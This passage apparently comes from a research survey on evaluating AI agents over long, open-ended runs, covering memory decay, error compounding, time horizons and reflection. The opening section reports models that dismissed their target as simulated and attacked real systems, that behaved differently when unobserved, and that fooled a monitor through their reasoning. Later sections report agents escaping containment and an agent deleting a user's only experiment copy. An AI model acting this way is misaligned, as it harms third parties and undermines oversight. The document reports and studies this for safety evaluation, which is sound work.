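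The first report blamed the set-up more than the models. It accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it noted that the newest of them had stopped once it realized that its target was real. Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes changing the evidence in front of them, and reached a harsher conclusion:

| Model | What it concluded about the target | What it did | What the reruns showed |
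|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company, but part of the exercise | Continued | It attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was simulated | Continued | It stopped only when the evidence of a real system was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | It was simulated, then real | Stopped | It usually continued |

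The September report describes two failings. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Mythos 5, for example, took the 2026 date on the computers as a sign that the environment was staged. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The other failing is recklessness, or continuing a task when doing so could cause harm. In Mythos 5's case, harmful software ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company the model hadn't known existed.

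The internal research model shows how misleading a single run can be. In July, its run looked like evidence that newer models behave better, but the reruns suggest that it may have stopped by chance.

Isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorized actions.

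### Do agents behave the same way outside a test?

Researchers who use a test to predict an agent's conduct usually assume that the agent would do the same in real use. That can fail if its behavior depends on whether it thinks the situation is real. Let $q$ be the share of episodes in which the agent concludes that the situation is fake, $h_f$ the rate of harmful actions in those episodes, and $h_r$ the rate in the others. The overall rate of harm is

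$$H = q\,h_f + (1-q)\,h_r$$

The familiar worry is that an agent will behave better when it suspects a test, so that $h_f$ is lower than $h_r$ and the test makes the agent look too safe. A test can also make an agent look too dangerous. Suppose an agent does harm in 40% of the episodes it considers fake and in none of the others. If it considers 80% of test episodes and 5% of real episodes fake, its rate of harm is 32% in the test and 2% in real use.

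Anthropic's September experiments fit the second pattern better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

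These figures also show that the models doubted the situation was real in at least 82% of runs for Mythos 5 and at least about a third for the two newer models. The true rates must be at least a little higher, because models sometimes reached the same conclusion and did no harm. But the rates for ordinary tests could be much lower, because this scenario was unusual. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and some of the messages supposedly from humans were written by a language model and read that way.

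Believing that the environment is simulated is also different from believing that someone is testing one's conduct. An agent in a hacking exercise knows that it is in an exercise, but it may not suspect that the researchers care whether it stays within bounds. Measuring one of these beliefs therefore can't replace measuring the other.

An agent can reasonably have some suspicion that its environment is simulated. Anthropic points out that many training environments are simulations, so a model may lean toward that conclusion whenever it is unsure. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation, then sees evidence that is 100 times more likely in the real world. The odds are still about 10 to 1 in favor of a simulation. An agent that reasoned perfectly would call the environment fake, but there would still be about a 9% chance that its next action would hurt a real company.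 Whether the agent acts as if that chance were zero matters more than whether it calls the environment fake.

A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested also doesn't show what caused its behavior. Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation, which would make its conduct look like an honest mistake. But when Anthropic made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often and mostly carried on as before. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A model's statements about its situation are therefore weak evidence of what it believes, and an agent that never mentions a test may still have noticed one.

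A better check is to change the clues and see whether the model's actions change, as Anthropic did in its reruns. This works only for clues that the researchers can fake convincingly. A model in a simulation may correctly conclude that it is in one, and Anthropic says it can't separate the effect of that conclusion from the model's willingness to do harm.

The stated belief also made an automated monitor meant to catch such behavior less effective. When Anthropic gave it the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to classify them as having no real stakes. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning should not always be removed, though, because the monitor needed it to detect any problem with the internal research model's behavior.

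### Measuring more than success

In a closed environment, a grader can compare the final state with the starting state and attribute every difference to the agent. In an open one, somebody else may have made the change. If the ledger shows two refunds on order 4417, the grader has to know who issued each one, and when, before it can say whether the agent made a mistake. A test in an open environment therefore has to measure several things besides the result:

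| What to measure | In the refund example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer has her $40 | The final state of the ledger |
| Timing | The agent paid while a refund was still due | A record of when each change happened |
| Side effects | The agent changed nothing else | A record of who made each change |
| Containment | The agent touched no system outside the shop | A record of outside connections that the agent can't edit |

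Evaluating an agent in an open environment requires measuring the harm it does to others as well as its success rate. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks but occasionally attacks a third party is worse than one that completes 85% and never does, and averaging success rates with attack rates would not show how much worse.

Containment failures are also too rare for an ordinary benchmark to measure. Anthropic's first review found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that rate, researchers would need about 70,000 runs without an incident. The one-in-23,500 figure is rough, because a run with no route to the internet can't fail in this way. If most of the reviewed runs had no such route, the risk for an agent that has one could be far higher.

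The unit of observation also changes. The usual standard error formula assumes that episodes are independent, as OpenAI's agents were supposed to be. Once they could communicate, one agent's discovery affected what hundreds of others did, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Their results are closer to one measurement of a large group's behavior than to 1,200 separate measurements of a single agent's, and a different group might have behaved differently.

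Researchers can test part of this without running an agent. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Checking routes covers the openings people know about, which would have been enough to catch the configuration mistake. It would have helped less with OpenAI's agents, which got out through a previously unknown weakness.

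## What happens when the agent runs for days or weeks?

Resetting the environment every few minutes erases whatever an agent has done, so a short test can't show how the agent's past affects its later work. Longer jobs remove this protection. But "long" can mean three different things:

| Kind of length | Example in the shop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps | Move the catalog to a new website in one afternoon, through 500 linked tool calls | One mistake can spoil the steps after it |
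| Long continuous work | Write and debug stock-control software, which would take a programmer a week | Each fix reveals new problems |
| Intermittent action over weeks | Watch a supplier's prices for a month and reorder kettles at the right moment | The agent must decide when to act and remember what it has done |

A job can be long in more than one way, and testing an agent on one kind of long job gives weak evidence about how it will handle the others. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) call agents of the third kind "long-lived" to distinguish them from agents that work non-stop on a hard problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines such agents by the saved state that shapes their later actions, so an agent that wakes for one minute a day can qualify.

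### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how well models do long tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure when leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving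 rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The time horizon concerns the second kind of length. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours within a working day. METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat. It counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, so a long horizon doesn't show that an agent can watch a supplier's prices for a month.

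The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

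### How errors compound

The simplest model of a task with many steps assumes that the agent must get every step right, that each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, and that the steps are independent. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.86% | 87% | 50% |
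| 99.9% | 90% | 61% |

Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing 500 steps can make a mistake on only about one step in 720. But all three assumptions are wrong for real agents.

First, agents can repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error on a share $e$ of its steps and repairs a share $r$ of those errors, its chance of success becomes

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs 86% of its errors has about an even chance of finishing 500 steps with no unrepaired errors, so the error rate alone tells us little about whether a long run will succeed.

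Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. METR found that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each task, it would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on only 1.6% of them.

Finally, errors come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 recorded runs in software engineering, computer use and science. The runs averaged between 10 and 33 steps depending on the benchmark, and the longest had 200. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software engineering and computer use runs also had a label for every step.

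| Chance that the next step is wrong | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| After a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| After a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Clustering makes flawless runs more common than the simple model predicts. At the software engineering rates, about one step in 21 would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, only 0.7% of 100-step runs would contain none. With clustering, the figure is $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%. The clusters don't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a hard task can also produce many mistakes close together.

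### Where early errors surface

Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning, such as choosing a strategy that couldn't work. This mistake often became apparent several steps later, as a rejected command or a repeated action. Two language models classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of those in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. An engineer who fixes the most common mistakes may therefore miss the earlier ones that caused them.

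Some early errors never became visible. In 84.1% of failed software engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, although the benchmark's grader recorded a failure. The owner of a shop without such a grader might believe that the job was done.

Recovery seems to depend heavily on feedback from the environment. Software engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests revealed that something was wrong. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. The repair rate $r$ therefore depends on the environment as well as the agent, and an agent that recovers well when it has software tests to run may recover badly without them.

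In about 43% of failed runs, there was no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Even when there is a turning point, it is hard to find. The best of six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Scout, that did better. Using Scout to choose among several attempts by the same agent raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

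An agent can also do damage in a run that graders mark as solved. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in such runs. Many of the 65 came late in long runs, when the agent was clearing space to keep going. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

### Weeks of replayed events

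None of those tasks required an agent to choose which day to act. Jin and colleagues tested this choice by replaying several weeks of real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts. The agent received the data in its original order under a simulated clock, so it saw only what was available at each moment. All the data came from after 1 March 2026, later than the models' known training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized what happened next.

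Their environment, ReLiveGym, has eight tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Daily digest | Deliver a digest once a day |
| Price check | Check market prices and send notifications according to fixed rules |
| Web filing | Track company filings through a website |
| Web broker operations | Handle trades on a website within hours of an event |
| Breakout news detection | Send an alert before news moves a market price |
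| Resolution detection | Report that a disputed question is settled, but not too early |
| Forecast portfolio | Forecast events and revise the forecasts, with more credit for being right early |
| Popularity prediction | Pick out Reddit posts that will become popular |

Eight models attempted these tasks using three methods of deciding when to act. In the sleep method, the agent chooses how long to wait before continuing. In the watcher method, it writes a small program that monitors the data and wakes it when necessary. In the cron method, named after a common scheduling program, the agent starts at scheduled times, which it can add, change or delete.

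No method was best across all tasks and models. On breakout news detection, watcher and cron beat sleep by about five points for the GPT models, but the method made no clear difference for Qwen. Cron did worst on the forecasting task. Its agents woke most often, and each time they tended to push their forecasts closer to a definite yes or no, which left them confident in wrong forecasts. On the two website tasks, some agents using the sleep method skipped whole days.

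GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-terra did best on the tasks that required the most reasoning, while Qwen-3.7-plus did best on routine ones such as the daily digest. For each task, Jin and colleagues took the five strongest models and divided the variance in their scores among the model, the timing method, the combination of the two, and repeated runs of the same set-up. Repeated runs accounted for the largest share on every task, even resolution detection, where the choice of model explained 44% of the variance.

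A longer test would average out some of this variation, such as whether an agent happens to send a particular alert, but not habits that last for a whole run. On popularity prediction, one Qwen agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while agents that woke every six hours scored 38. A Claude Haiku agent delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. Jin and colleagues argue that a test of long-lived agents should measure such differences. This seems right, since a shop that runs one agent for a month gets the result of a single run rather than the average of many.

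Running several copies of an agent at once can help when poor behavior shows early. Jin and colleagues started three copies, accepted each day's actions from the copy with the best record so far, and dropped weaker copies on days 2 and 7. On popularity prediction, this raised the average score in all six combinations of model and timing method they tested, at about 1.6 times the cost. For GPT-5.6-luna with the sleep method, the score rose from 43.3 to 49.2. The standard error of that gain is roughly 6 to 8 points, with three to six runs per set-up, so the improvement across all six combinations is better evidence than any single gain. The approach did not consistently help on breakout news.

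### What ReLiveGym leaves out

ReLiveGym's clock stops while the model computes its response, unlike the clock in Gaia2. Jin and colleagues consider this a reasonable simplification because their agents act rarely over several weeks. The pause matters little for a daily digest but more for breakout news, where an alert is useful only before the price moves. A slow model can get full credit for an alert that would have come too late in real time.

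Cost limits also affect the results. Every run has a fixed budget and ends when it is spent. With one memory method, Qwen agents using watchers on the breakout news task saw only 26% of the test period on average, so their score depends on how quickly they spend the budget as well as on their judgment. The researchers also left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.6-sol, when cheaper ones from the same family could already spend $20 in a single run. The results show what agents can do on a small budget and may understate what the best models could do with a larger one.

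The study ran only one to three episodes of each task, so Jin and colleagues draw conclusions about groups of models and methods and do not rank individual combinations.

### How stored state goes bad

An agent that runs for weeks produces more text than fits in its model's context window. When the history exceeded 60,000 tokens, ReLiveGym's harness discarded the oldest parts but kept the instructions. Another common solution is context compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary. Many harnesses also save notes or past conversations in a searchable memory.

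Suppose the shop's agent spends three weeks on a dispute with the kettle supplier, who agrees to replace only the faulty kettles from batch 12. If a summary omits the batch number, the agent will later make the wrong claim, and nothing in the summary will show that a detail is missing. The agent has to decide what to keep before it knows which details it will need.

Losses compound over repeated compactions, much as errors compound over repeated steps. If each summary keeps the batch number with probability 0.95, the number survives 20 summaries only 36% of the time. The chance of survival is higher for details treated as important in every summary and lower for those that look trivial. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can do well on a general test of recall and still lose the exact date or identifier needed for a later action.

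Stored facts can also go out of date. If the supplier changes its return period from 30 days to 14, both versions may stay in memory, and a search may return the old one because its wording is closer to the agent's question. Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence in this way. Deleting old entries doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent may need to know which rule applied when the shop placed its order.

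Finally, the memory system can fail. If it stops saving new notes on Tuesday, searches will still return Monday's, and the agent will keep writing fluent replies. This failure resembles the silent tool faults described earlier, except that the faulty tool holds the agent's record of its own work.

### AgingBench

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure this kind of decline. A program generates a series of conversations, called sessions, about subjects such as a software project or someone's budget and diet. It plants facts in them, changes some of those facts later and adds similar ones that are easy to confuse with them. After session $t$, the memory becomes

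$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the existing memory, $H_t$ is the new conversation, $U$ is the memory system's way of updating itself, and $\theta$ is its settings, including which model it uses. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions whose answers the program knows. These questions leave the memory unchanged, so the test doesn't affect what it measures.

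The benchmark separates four ways in which memory can decline:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | How AgingBench measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary or note leaves out a fact | Share of facts no longer stored |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored |
| Revision | The agent uses an old value | Share of changed facts answered with an old value |
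| Maintenance | An event such as a model replacement removes stored facts | Extra loss compared with a matched run without the event |

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models in six scenarios. They did some 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. The main tests had 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with three different series of conversations per scenario. For the maintenance test, they replaced the model at session 30. These are the losses for six of the memory systems with GPT-6-luna:

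| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, which searches the raw conversations | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summarize | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

None of these systems was best on all four measures. Naive RAG and MemoryOS kept every fact but often returned an old value. Consolidating usually gave the current value of a changed fact but lost almost all the facts tested by the compression measure. An average score would hide this difference, which matters to a shop whose prices change weekly but whose supplier contracts don't.

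A stronger model helped only with memory steps that the model itself performed. With self-managed notes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6-luna for the whole run reduced compression loss from 76% to 9%, because the model wrote the notes. With Naive RAG, interference loss stayed at 37%, because the search often failed to retrieve the right passage.

Changing the model partway through could also destroy information. The largest loss was in the Consolidating system's runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the replacement removed a further 64% of stored facts. A team that tests an upgrade only on fresh conversations would miss such a loss. A newer model isn't necessarily safer. When each model ran the Consolidating system from the start, Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of facts and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%.

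Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions to find out where answers went wrong. For example, an agent might answer 55% of questions correctly under ordinary conditions, 80% with a perfect search of its own memory, and 95% when given the relevant original conversations. Searching the memory would then account for 25 points of the loss, what the agent wrote down for 15, and using the evidence badly for 5. The researchers treat this breakdown as a guide to what needs repair, not as an exact division of causes.

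Users may not notice these failures. As similar facts accumulated, the Naive RAG agent rarely abstained and increasingly gave someone else's value. The prompt called for only a value, which discouraged abstaining. But when Zhu and colleagues turned the questions into tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy fell further, and only a minority of wrong replies included a request for the missing information.

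AgingBench shows these mechanisms clearly because it plants the facts and controls how many similar ones appear. But its percentages don't predict how fast a real agent's memory will decline, because real conversations have a different mix of repeated, changed and irrelevant facts. It also tested mostly cheaper models, and its 50 sessions simulate a long deployment without any real time passing.

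### Eight months on one project

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a single real deployment. From January to August 2026, Helwig developed simulation software almost entirely through Claude Code, in one line of work that continued across repeated context compactions. By the end, the project had about 633,000 lines of code.

After compaction, the agent often kept the plan but lost the reasons for it. It also repeated work. In three consecutive sessions, it proposed building a component that already existed. Better recall would not have prevented this, because the design documents were in its context each time.

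Adding more reminders led people to skim past them. Before Helwig introduced stricter rules for when to show them, warnings about outdated claims appeared on roughly four in five prompts that involved building, investigating or deciding something. In a ten-day test with the stricter rules, the system showed three reminders over 68 prompts. Helwig judged all three relevant, but two responded to automatic messages that nobody needed to act on.

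From July, Helwig recorded every call to the memory system's hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at moments such as the start of a session. Of 78,933 calls, 85 failed. All but one failed in the first three weeks, and none failed in the last 20 days. The causes included text that one program could not read and several programs trying to use the database at once.

One fault was in the configuration. The backup model for searching the memory produced lists of 768 numbers, but the index required 1,024, so the backup could never have worked and only added delay whenever the main model failed. The project's 580 offline tests could not have caught the problems with live response times found on the first day of more detailed recording, because they never contacted a running model server.

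Helwig reports that none of the 85 failures was silent. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the 85 include only failures that the hooks could detect. The fall in failures is good evidence that particular bugs went away, but daily activity during the last ten-day test was only about a sixth of the usual level.

A single case can show that a problem occurs in real work, and sometimes what caused it, but not how common it is elsewhere. This case also can't show that Helwig's memory system improved the project, because there was no comparable period without it, and the models and the developer's skills changed over the eight months. Helwig and the agent also built the system, ran it and judged the results. Helwig acknowledges these limits and has preregistered a test that would switch off the reminders for 14 days and count how often the agent proposes rebuilding something that already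 exists.

### Measuring a history

When an agent keeps its state, its tenth day depends on the previous nine. The unit of observation is then the agent's whole history, and the quantity to estimate is a curve

$$R(d) = \Pr(\text{the agent acts correctly on day } d \mid \text{it has run since day } 0)$$

A benchmark that tests fresh agents estimates only $R(0)$, the success rate at the start of the run. An average over the whole run can also mislead, because it hides changes over time. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time throughout ten weeks and another falls steadily from 98% to 62%, both average 80%, but only the first is worth keeping for an eleventh week.

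Histories are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and the results within each one are related. Suppose researchers run $N$ histories with $T$ graded actions in each, and any two results in the same history have correlation $\rho$. Together they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Six agents that each act once a day for 28 days produce 168 results. With $\rho = 0.3$, these are worth only about 18 independent ones, and the standard error of an 80% score is 9.3 percentage points instead of 3.1. Doubling the length of each run raises the effective number from about 18 to 19, while doubling the number of runs raises it to 37. Researchers still need long runs to see the later part of the curve, but extra days can't replace extra histories.

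How a study measures time also matters. AgingBench counts sessions and ReLiveGym counts simulated days, while Helwig's agent did far more work on some days than on others. If memory declines because similar entries accumulate, it may decline more in a busy week than in a quiet month.

If the weakest agents run out of money in the second week, the average for the rest can rise even though none of them has improved. The curve therefore has to include agents that stopped early as well as those still running.

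## Does reflection still help when feedback is unreliable?

As well as facts, an agent's memory can hold lessons from its own mistakes. Reflexion, the early method in which an agent retries a failed task with notes on what went wrong, solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld games this way. Such notes help only under four conditions, and the assumptions of the early studies supplied all of them:

| What reflection needs | In the refund example | Assumptions that supply it |
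|---|---|---|
| A signal that the attempt failed | The agent learns that its refund on order 4417 was wrong | Correct grader, trusted tools |
| A true account of why | The agent can tell that the order record was out of date | Trusted tools, and a short run with few steps to blame |
| Another attempt from the same start | The shop has its $40 back and the agent can try again | Constrained environment with a reset |
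| A next task similar enough for the lesson to apply | The next return follows the same policy and uses the same tools | Fixed model version, constrained environment |

Shinn and colleagues had a dependable failure signal in most of their tests. ALFWorld reported when the agent had completed a task, and a simple rule made the agent reflect if it took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. On HotPotQA, the signal came from the stored correct answer, which the shop doesn't have for its real customers.

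### Self-correction without the answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model has to decide for itself whether its answer needs correcting. Models answered a question, then reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The researchers ran this both with and without using the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

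| Model and test | First answer | With correct answers to say when to stop | Without them, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school math) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule prevented a review from turning a right answer into a wrong one, which may explain much of the gain. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer, two extra guesses would have raised its score from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to what it achieved by reflecting.

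Without the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues also argue that researchers should compare reflection with other methods that use the same number of model calls. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

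These scores describe models from 2023 and are a poor guide to current ones, but the reason for the decline still applies. Let $\theta$ be the success rate on first attempts, $f$ the share of successes that a check wrongly flags as failures, and $g$ the share of failures that it misses. If reflection repairs a flagged failure with probability $r$ and spoils a flagged success with probability $h$, it changes the success rate by

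$$(1-\theta)(1-g)\,r - \theta f h$$

When correct answers are available, $f$ is zero and reflection can't lower the success rate. Suppose the check misses 20% of failures, and $r$ and $h$ are both 50%. An agent that starts with a 60% success rate gains from reflecting unless the check wrongly flags more than 53% of its successes. For an agent that starts at 90%, the limit is 9%, so a better agent needs a more accurate failure signal.

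### Tests, tools and training

The signal can also come from outside the model. Huang and colleagues point out that running a program against tests shows whether it works, and that search engines and calculators can check other kinds of answer. Shinn and colleagues' results on 50 hard Rust programming problems suggest that running tests helps. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 52% when it reflected without running tests, and 68% when it reflected and ran tests. Both reflection results differ from GPT-4 alone by only four problems, so this is modest evidence.

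External checks can be wrong too. The Reflexion agent wrote its own tests, and on MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed them were incorrect, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues use this difference to explain why Reflexion beat GPT-4 alone on HumanEval but not on MBPP.

More recent work trains models to correct themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced this gap by 76.0%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

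The models could therefore already fix many of the planted errors. They did worse on mistakes that models had made themselves, fixing only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when Tsui presented them as the user's. The models may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest, in which case only outside information would help.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites two methods, SCoRe (2024) and S²R (2025), as evidence that reinforcement learning, rather than imitation of examples, makes self-correction usable. Tsui's results suggest that imitation can also work, at least on planted errors.

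*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also trains a model on tool errors, by having it practice several ways of recovering from each failed call. This improved Qwen3-8B's error recovery by 5.7% and its overall accuracy by 4.0% on a test of multi-turn tool use.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, compared training with a structured memory. They decided in advance whether each episode required the agent to retry, switch to another tool or give up, so that a lucky retry would not look like good judgment. The memory lists alternative tools and rules for retrying, and records how often earlier episodes recovered after each kind of error from each tool. Unlike a Reflexion note, it counts many outcomes instead of explaining one. On 402 new customer service tasks, Qwen3-4B's scores were:

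| Version | Working tools | Faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With the memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The memory helped more than training did, but it relied on a correct grader, which the shop's agent would not have. It updated its counts after every episode using the benchmark's own verdict. The test was also deliberately severe. Ordinary tool calls were set to work only 60% of the time, and the test gave no credit for stopping when a task was impossible.

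### ReliabilityBench

A direct comparison of agents with and without reflection under tool faults comes from Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*. The benchmark describes reliability as a surface with three dimensions:

$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{average over tasks of } \Pr(\text{all } k \text{ runs succeed} \mid \varepsilon, \lambda)$$

$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$ is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ separate runs of the same task, where $\varepsilon$ is how heavily the request has been reworded and $\lambda$ is the level of tool faults. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$, this is pass^k. In the shop, $R(2, 0.2, 0.2)$ is the chance that the agent handles a reworded refund request correctly twice in a row while about 17.5% of its tool calls go wrong.

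The idea is useful because these problems can interact. An agent might cope with either a timeout or a rambling customer, but not with both together. Gupta measured six points on the surface, all at $k=2$, by testing three levels of rewording with and without faults. Light rewording used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements, while medium rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and code checked the final state of each.

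Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each attempted the tasks as ReAct and as Reflexion agents. Running everything twice gave 480 episodes per model, and tests of individual fault types added 320 more. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with medium rewording. GPT-4o did about as well at 82 times the cost. In the fault-type tests, agents succeeded 98.75% of the time with timeouts and 93.75% with request limits, a difference of four episodes out of 80.

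Some of the published numbers are hard to interpret. The paper presents the 96.9% both as pass@1 and as pass^2 without faults, but the figure matches 155 successes in 160 single episodes, including those with faults. It also reports that ReAct passed both runs on 75% of travel tasks when tools worked, which isn't possible with five travel tasks at three levels of rewording.

When tools failed, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults. The gap is 13.5 points before rounding, and its standard error is

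$$\sqrt{\frac{0.809 \times 0.191}{47} + \frac{0.673 \times 0.327}{52}} \approx 0.087$$

or 8.7 points. The gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3 points in Reflexion's favor to 31 in ReAct's. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the faults came from repeated runs of the same 20 tasks. It would take about 160 faults per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, so the result is only suggestive. Both models are also old.

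The recovery figures count only explicit errors, such as timeouts and request limits. As in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the tool call doesn't run when one of these errors occurs, so retrying is always safe. The test did not include refunds that go through but appear to fail, where a wrong diagnosis does the most harm.

Reflection could plausibly make faults worse. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failed steps left in an agent's history reduce its chance of succeeding afterwards, and reflection adds more text about failure to that history. The paper's remedy is to reward agents in training for the share of their tool calls that are valid. This would discourage malformed calls, but it would not discourage an agent from issuing the same refund twice if the payment system accepts both requests.

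### Training reflection on realistic failures

Agent-Reflex, the method that Dong, Yang and colleagues built from logged tool errors, trains reflection into the model. One type of training example works like this:

1. The researchers take a failed run and find the first wrong step.
2. They restore the environment to its state just before that step and show the model a rule for recovering.
3. The model continues from there, and they keep the new run only if a checker confirms that it completed the task.
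4. They delete the rule from the saved example, so that the model learns to recover without it.

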